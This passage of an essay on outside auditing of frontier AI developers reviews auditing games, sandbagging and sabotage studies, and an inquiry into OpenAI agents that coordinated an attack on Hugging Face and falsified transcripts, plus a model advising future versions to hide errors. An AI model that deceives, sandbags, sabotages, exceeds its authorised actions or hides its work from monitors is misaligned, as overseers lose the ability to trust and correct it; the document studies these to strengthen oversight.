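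Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a frontier company could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, since barring them entirely might leave too few experts. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could then act as a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the work. To help prevent this, they would require lead auditors to sign their findings, which they say has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead a reason to question its specialists, but it won't help if the lead can't understand their answers.

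OpenAI's November arrangement has a related weakness, because it is unclear who, if anyone, will combine the reports from METR and Transluce into a single conclusion about the company. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards), and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests, each under a separate agreement with OpenAI.

### Testing auditors with planted faults

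Researchers can test auditors with an auditing game, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask the auditors to find it without telling them what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a well-known game that Anthropic ran in 2025.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude to please reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, at the expense of what people wanted. The model learnt of 52 fictional biases that such graders might have, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Anthropic then trained it to conceal this objective when asked about it. Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and some of its training data found the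 objective. The fourth, which could only use the model through an API, failed despite extensive efforts.

Access may well matter a great deal to the outcome, but four teams are too few to show that it does. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access.

Anthropic also could not repeat the game with the same people, because they knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is "near-impossible". So Anthropic built AI agents to do the auditing. A single agent solved the 2025 game 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The agents relied heavily on searching the training data and on tools for inspecting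 the model's internal workings. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate their ability.

Later results make the value of deep access less clear. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the models' internal workings did less well, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The agent often failed to use a tool enough, or could not separate useful evidence from noise. It ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so human experts might get more from the same tools. Still, access to a model's internals is of little use to auditors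 who lack the skill to interpret them.

The tools' success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on one group of models that had learnt their behaviour from written descriptions. Its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on models that had learnt from examples and then gone through the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. An auditor could do very well on one group and badly on the other, so a single score is a poor guide to how it would do on a real fault.

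Human auditors' results also vary greatly with how well the fault is hidden. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that did not. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor with two hours to review its reports classified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating transcripts were a small fraction of the total. The auditor found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores himself. Choosing which records to read is an ordinary audit skill, and here it mattered more than any technical tool. But the auditor was an Anthropic researcher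 who does similar work on real releases, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

Evaluators did much worse against models designed to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game with staff from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two. It classified one of the five models correctly, catching one underperformer but missing the other and wrongly flagging all three normal models. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

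Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average, and one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't prove that the team was worse than chance. It is still discouraging, because these were specialists with a good deal of access. The game was deliberately hard, since the first team trained the underperformance directly into the models, as a dishonest developer might. Accidental sandbagging could be easier to spot. Taylor and colleagues also found that retraining a sandbagging model on one correct demonstration of the task restored its full performance. An assurer may therefore be able to measure what a model can do without being able to tell whether it was sandbagging.

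### The Hugging Face inquiry

Auditing games leave out much of an auditor's job, such as deciding which records to request. An inquiry in summer 2026 tested more of that job. In July, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on a hacking test began to coordinate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outsiders tried to establish what happened.

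The three-person team consisted of two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first agreed to two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

The inquiry covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together or hid their actions. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether the planned fixes were adequate or how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR thinks a full inquiry should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR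 urges independent root cause investigations*.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, it would have relied on a small part of the record, chosen by the company under investigation.

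The investigators then checked whether the larger set was complete, much as a financial auditor would. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because the transcripts had gaps. With a sample of 100, an estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the check was reasonable but imprecise.

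Reading the evidence was a bigger problem than collecting it. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and one failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt wrote in August that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

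GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. A later inquiry could have another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts and compare the results, though the company under investigation would have to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

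The investigators also could not question the main model in the attack, and had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, called the inquiry "not exactly a complete study". METR says much the same in more detail, and adds that nobody could have done similar work in the time without AI help. The account of what the agents did is fairly well supported, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that sent them. The accounts of particular agents' reasoning are less certain, because some came from AI summaries that nobody fully checked. The inquiry also did not assess OpenAI's own report about the attack. METR did not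 see that report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

### What no assurer can attest to yet

No assurer can soundly attest that a model will not cause serious harm once the public is using it. Evaluators doubt that test results carry over to real use. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation at each step. Testing one agent alone, for example, would probably not have shown what hundreds would do together in the Hugging Face attack.

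The timing of tests also limits what an assurer can attest to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but it is right about the timing. An assurer who sees only the finished model can't attest to how the company used earlier versions.

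Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, in a statement quoted by NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Anthropic has measured how realistic its automated audits look by counting how often an AI judge mistakes an audit transcript for the real one. In scenarios designed to tempt a model into cheating, the judge made this mistake 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditing agent real instructions, tools and code raised the figure to 32.8%. A perfect imitation would score about 50% if the judge has to choose between one real and one staged transcript. Better materials helped less in very high-stakes scenarios, which matter most, because the task itself looked implausible.

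Evaluators can still support narrower statements. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) contains a more formal example, based on broad access at several companies. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from a company that was actively looking. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. A competent assurer can responsibly say little more than this, even though the conclusion limits the risk only for companies that are looking and will soon be out of date.

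### How to examine an assurer

The auditing games could become an examination. An examiner would give each assurer a set of models, some with planted faults and some without, and count the faults the assurer found and its false alarms. False alarms must count because an assurer that flagged every model would find every fault. The examiner would also have to plant the faults in several ways, given how much the method affected the results in AuditBench. Each examination would need new models, because the AuditBench models are public and assurers can practise on them.

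Such an examination could also cover the other three kinds of competence. The examiner might omit a crucial step from a biology marking scheme, leave a former employee with access to a test server, or swap in a log from a different model version. An assurer who finds a hidden goal in a model might still miss the swapped log.

A good examination would let readers estimate how much a clean opinion lowers the chance of a hidden fault. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having one. If the assurer finds such faults 58% of the time, the rate for AuditBench's best tool, and never raises a false alarm, a clean opinion reduces the chance to about 4.5%. If the assurer finds them only 35.5% of the time, the rate for ordinary chat, the chance falls to 6.7%. The calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but real ones may be harder to find.

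The main obstacle to examining assurers is the amount of work. An examiner would need to give each assurer about 39 faulty models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that finds 80% of faults from one that finds 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. The first phase of the sandbagging game took 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, the examination would take each assurer about 1,250 person-hours, not counting tests for false alarms. AI agents can repeat a test as often as the examiner likes, but Anthropic warns that they also fail in ways that people don't, so they are an imperfect substitute for human auditors.

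Repeating a sample of finished audits would be cheaper. A second team would work from the first team's file and see whether it reached the same conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail to make this possible, and to write down their questions and measures of success before seeing any results. In the Hugging Face case, another team could draw a fresh sample of 100 messages and repeat the completeness check, if OpenAI let it see the transcripts.

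In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI set a partial precedent for comparing evaluators when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models and published what it found. Anthropic says that OpenAI's results taught it about limitations in its own models. But each company used different tests, so it would be hard to tell whether a disagreement came from the tests or from the people running them. Agreement would not be conclusive either, because in a field of a few dozen organisations, two teams may well use similar methods and miss the same fault. Repeat audits could therefore supplement planted faults but not replace them.

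## What assurers may see and publish

Even a skilled assurer can vouch only for what the auditee lets it examine, and its readers learn only what it is allowed to publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated access and publication terms with outside assessors, and the agreements show how much access developers are currently willing to give.

### What each kind of access allows

With API access, an assurer can send prompts to a model and read its answers. An assurer who has only the system card can't check even a simple claim such as "this model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent". Outside teams have tested early versions of OpenAI's models with their own methods since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. API access is enough to check many claims about what a model does when asked, but it provides much weaker evidence about why the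 model does it, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests.

Some assessors can also read a model's written reasoning in full. Developers gave METR this access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a summary of its policy research, argues that assessors need access to a model's internals to deal with this. One technique is steering, in which researchers alter the model's internal activity as it runs. They might weaken its representation of the thought "this is a test" and see whether it behaves worse. An ordinary API does not allow this, so an assurer without access to internals cannot properly check the claim that "the model behaves well even when it doesn't suspect a test". Access does not guarantee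 a good answer, since the AuditBench agent did worse with tools for reading internals than with better prompts.

Training records include the rewards a model received, transcripts of its attempts at tasks and notes of any changes the developer made. Outsiders cannot check a claim such as "we never rewarded this model for hiding its mistakes" without these records, because the finished model may show no sign of what happened. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Someone could find those instructions by searching the training transcripts but might never see them when chatting with the released model.

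Assurers need to interview staff to verify claims about how a company makes decisions in practice. "Any member of the safety team can delay a release" may accurately summarize the written policy, but an assurer can learn only from the staff whether everyone on the team believes that using this power would end their career.

Internal messages differ from interviews as evidence because people wrote them at the time, usually without expecting an assurer to read them. Suppose a developer claims that no manager knew about a failed safety test before a launch. Any manager who did know has a reason to deny it in an interview, so the assurer would need the messages sent before the launch.

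### How assurers can protect secrets

Assurers often need information that a competitor would like to have. For example, a description of how a company rewards its models in training is both evidence about safety and a valuable trade secret. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry about embedded staff taking such information to rivals.

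The simplest protection is to make assessors work on site. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test how the company monitors its own agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. These rules make it hard to copy documents, but assessors can still remember what they read and take it to a competitor. A cooling-off period, during which a former assessor may not work for a competitor, would reduce that risk.

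Assessors also have their own confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An organisation that holds secrets from several developers is still an attractive target for thieves. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

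Companies negotiating a merger with a competitor often use a "clean team", a small separate group that reads both sides' commercial secrets and passes on only its conclusions. An assurer could similarly have two people read a developer's training code and tell their colleagues only whether it rewarded deception. But the colleagues who sign the opinion couldn't check the work behind it.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer in which a program can use data that the person running it cannot read. An assurer could run its private biology questions on a model there without getting a copy of the weights, and the developer would not see the questions. This would work well for a test designed in advance, but poorly for an investigation in which the assurer decides what to read next based on what it has just read.

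### From the pledges to the agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their companies. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same and promised these evaluators "employee-like access".

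OpenAI published narrower principles for outside assessment later that month. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, the company and the assessor should agree on clearly defined claims, and access should be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual property limits. An employee's access is much less closely tied to a particular question, so the November agreements fit these principles much better than they fit Altman's promise.

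Anthropic was the first company to embed METR employees. On 15 October, it said that six of them had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

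OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It counts them towards its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements whose published terms are most detailed.

| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
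|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | Six people |
| Subject | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Material | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
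| Employees | Those OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest others | Those OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Publication | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly |

Apollo's four claims are that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring them could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions, according to Apollo's summary of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes.

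Apollo also needs an attestation from OpenAI before it can publish anything based on what the company's employees told it, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some control over the use of employee statements, which are often most useful when they contradict the company's account.

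Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes disagreements first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can also go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. The public will get less, because Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but is not allowed to publish any results about it. This is a serious gap because companies usually use their newest models internally before anyone else has them.

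OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest as well as for security. Transluce's published terms do not mention a cooling-off period. Such a period would address the companies' fear of losing secrets to rivals and would stop assessors from negotiating for jobs at the company they are assessing.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see model versions saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI has also agreed in outline to a second assessment, covering its monitoring systems. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

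### METR's proposal and Anthropic's tiers

In October, METR proposed a way to assess the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, METR wanted outside researchers to have much the same access to a company's code and computer systems as staff working on similar questions, including its model-training code and simulation tools. CNA reports that on 14 October METR also called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

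OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment at the company would be "less expansive" than this proposal. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the proposal. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission, and it can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The ban on architecture could still matter. Many safety arguments assume that a model does its important reasoning in text that people can read. That assumption would be weaker if the design let the model carry more of its thinking from one step to the next without writing it down. An assessor who can't see the design would have to take Anthropic's word on whether it does this.

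METR is also the only assessor in the highest of the three access tiers Anthropic is setting up. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. For now, the outside check on Anthropic's biological weapons claims is much more restricted than the check on the risk of losing control of its models. Security concerns could justify redacting weapons information from SecureBio's report without giving Anthropic a veto over the whole report.

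The other limit is the number of people. Anthropic has compared the METR arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people working full-time for four months, as Apollo's team will, have about 4,000 hours. That may be enough to answer a few specific questions but is far too little to review a whole company, so a small team still has to choose a narrow subject, even with an employee's access.

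### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI didn't deliver what it promised. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

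OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its key safety claims.

The critics are right about the promise itself. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR will get less access than it proposed. But whether the access is enough for the work depends on the assessor's task. Transluce can probably judge the quality of a selected set of tests without reading anyone's messages, although OpenAI's choice of tests could affect the result. Apollo's task is much harder to do with limited access, because Apollo has to say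 whether something happened anywhere in training or internal use.

That disagreement became public in early December. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was interpreting the whole assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision publicly while talks continued. Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

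The two accounts are compatible. The largest reinforcement learning run contains a great deal of material but is only part of one model's training. Apollo could use it to test the claim about training incentives for that run, but not to show that no model had attempted subversion during internal use. For that, Apollo needs records of what employees and their agents did with the models afterwards. Nightingale argued in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That seems likely for the claim about internal use unless OpenAI widens the scope. The forecast is less persuasive for the other claims, because Apollo could narrow them to the models and training it has seen.

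### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, in early October, before any of its embedded assessments began. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denies sharing any.

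OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and that they keep individual employment matters private.

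Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what it thinks the researchers mishandled. Talking to METR may have been part of Korbak's job, and OpenAI may still have found that he told METR something he shouldn't have. The policy could equally have been a pretext. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but OpenAI announced an agreement with METR about six weeks later. Korbak still called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

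Whatever the reason, the dismissals make interviews at OpenAI less reliable. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that working closely with outside safety groups could cost them their jobs. An employee who believes this will be cautious with an assessor, particularly one from Apollo, whose formal conversations with staff have to go on record. The assessor might then hear no complaints and wrongly conclude that there were none. Private interviews of the kind METR proposed would help. So would a written rule on what employees may tell an assessor, because staff could know in advance whether a conversation was safe.

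### What redactions and refusals tell a reader

Evidence may be missing from a report because the assurer saw it but could not publish it, or because the assurer never saw it. Withholding evidence the assurer has seen is normal in financial auditing, where the public almost never sees an auditor's working papers. A reader who trusts the assurer's competence and independence can still give its conclusion considerable weight. In its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, for example, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and tried to mark each place where that evidence informed METR's own conclusions. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the report.

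Readers are worse off when they don't know that information has been withheld. After the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose what it had removed. The November terms for Apollo and Transluce are better because both can explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

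A company's refusal to attest to a safety claim is weaker evidence of a problem if the company often refuses when it has nothing to hide. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a claim is false, and that the company would refuse 60% of the time if it were false and 20% of the time if it were true, perhaps because its lawyers are cautious. A refusal then raises the chance that the claim is false to 25%, and a signed attestation lowers it to about 5%. If the company refused equally often whether the claim was true or false, the reader would learn nothing from a refusal. So a single refused attestation in Apollo's report would be a reason for concern but not proof of a problem. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had readily attested to similar points elsewhere. An attestation can also be wrong, as METR found in 2025 when Anthropic corrected one of its answers.

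Financial auditors have fixed rules for evidence they cannot get. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, an auditor first asks management to lift any restriction it has imposed. If management refuses, the auditor usually takes the matter to the company's board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If no other way exists, and the missing evidence could matter but affects only a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which says that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that part. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise issues a disclaimer, which states that it cannot give an opinion. Under the standard, a restriction imposed by management may also affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk.

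Auditors treat some refused attestations even more strictly. Under ISA 580, which covers written statements from management, an auditor must disclaim an opinion on the accounts if management will not confirm in writing that it has provided all the relevant information. Such a confirmation would also be useful in an AI assessment. Apollo's attestations have the narrower purpose of letting it publish particular things that employees said.

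If Apollo followed the accountants' rules and never received records of internal use, it could give a conclusion on training incentives for the run it examined and a disclaimer on whether models had attempted subversion in internal use. It could not honestly sign a single favourable opinion on all four claims. Under ISA 210, which covers agreeing the terms of an audit, accountants must not accept a job if management's restrictions would clearly lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires the audit. An AI assessor has more reason to accept, because a pilot can lead to broader access later, but it should agree to assess only claims it expects to be able to check.

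## Who pays and who chooses the assurer

An assessor that hopes a pilot will lead to broader access has a reason not to upset the company that grants that access. Fees create the same problem. In most industries with outside audits, the auditee selects the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no market that worked differently.

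### When a lenient opinion pays

A lenient opinion pays the assurer when

F > p × L

F is the value of the future fees and access that the assurer keeps by being lenient, p is the chance that someone catches the assurer, and L is what the assurer loses if caught.

In this invented example, an assurer expects to earn $3 million from a developer over the next few years, and a harsh opinion has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, so F is $1.5 million. If there is a 5% chance that someone exposes an unjustified opinion, and exposure would cost the assurer $20 million in lawsuits and lost clients, p × L is $1 million. This is less than F, so the assurer gains financially by being lenient. The table changes one assumption at a time.

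| Change to the example | F | p × L | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| The developer also buys consulting worth $4 million, which it would withdraw just as readily | $3.5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| The assurer takes no fee, but values access to unreleased models at $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Someone else assigns the assurer, so a harsh opinion has only a 10% chance of costing it the work | $0.3 million | $1 million | No |
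| Rotation leaves only $1 million of future work to lose | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| Repeat checks raise the chance of exposure to 14.5% | $1.5 million | $2.9 million | No |
| Heavier penalties double the loss | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |

The 14.5% figure includes the original 5% and assumes that a second team re-examines a fifth of all opinions and exposes half of the unjustified ones it sees.

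For AI, p is probably low. A company with false accounts eventually runs out of money, but an opinion that a risk is "very low" is hard to prove wrong. If no accident happens, nobody learns whether the assurer was right, and if one does, the assurer can say that unlikely things sometimes happen.

Few assurers would make this calculation deliberately. Brundage and colleagues warn of both conscious and unconscious bias, and of implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings that could lose them future access. An honest assurer may find a friendly client's explanations more convincing than it should. The inequality still helps predict the direction of the pressure and which remedies would reduce it.

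### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. Written safeguards limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, and allowed the board to decertify anyone who filed false reports.

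Duflo and colleagues had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Low fees may explain how this happened. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, puts the cost of a full audit at 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 on average. Many auditors therefore probably never took all the measurements.

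The researchers and the board then tried a different system, randomly choosing about half of 473 plants in the state's two largest cities for two years of reformed audits. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

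Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 in the second year), and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new system. This is the most important result for AI because it rules out the explanation that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors. The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of plants under the new system in the band just below the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

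Pollution at the plants under the reform fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to about 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

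The trial tested all the changes as one package, so it can't show which of them produced the results. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just when the accuracy payments began, which is some weaker evidence that those payments mattered on their own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other parts also depend on each other. Auditors could pocket a higher fee and still take a bribe if there were no repeat checks, and without random assignment, an auditor who wants more work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

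### What carries over to AI

Before the reform, Gujarat already had auditor certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, but these did little while plants chose and paid their auditors. The main lesson for AI assurance is that a system relying on these measures alone could fail in the same way.

The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI assurance. Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers on a large scale, and there is no comparable evidence against AI assurers, several of which publish their methods and conflicts of interest.

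Repeat checks would also be harder for AI. Two engineers can test the same chimney a week apart with the same instrument and expect similar readings. A second AI assurer can rerun a test on the same version of a model, but it can't measure whether the risk of sabotage is "very low". Paying assurers for accuracy also requires a known right answer, which for AI could come from models with planted faults. An assurer might earn a bonus for finding them, though this would reward skill at detecting planted faults more than candour about real ones.

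The small number of leading AI developers also matters. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, depending on the year, 34 to 42 audit firms in the trial. Learning how a developer trains its models takes much longer than a day's visit to a dye works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor has to spend heavily to get to know a client.

The plants cleaned up because the pollution board punished them. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them. An honest opinion on an AI model may change very little if no regulator, insurer or customer acts on it.

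### Enron and Wirecard

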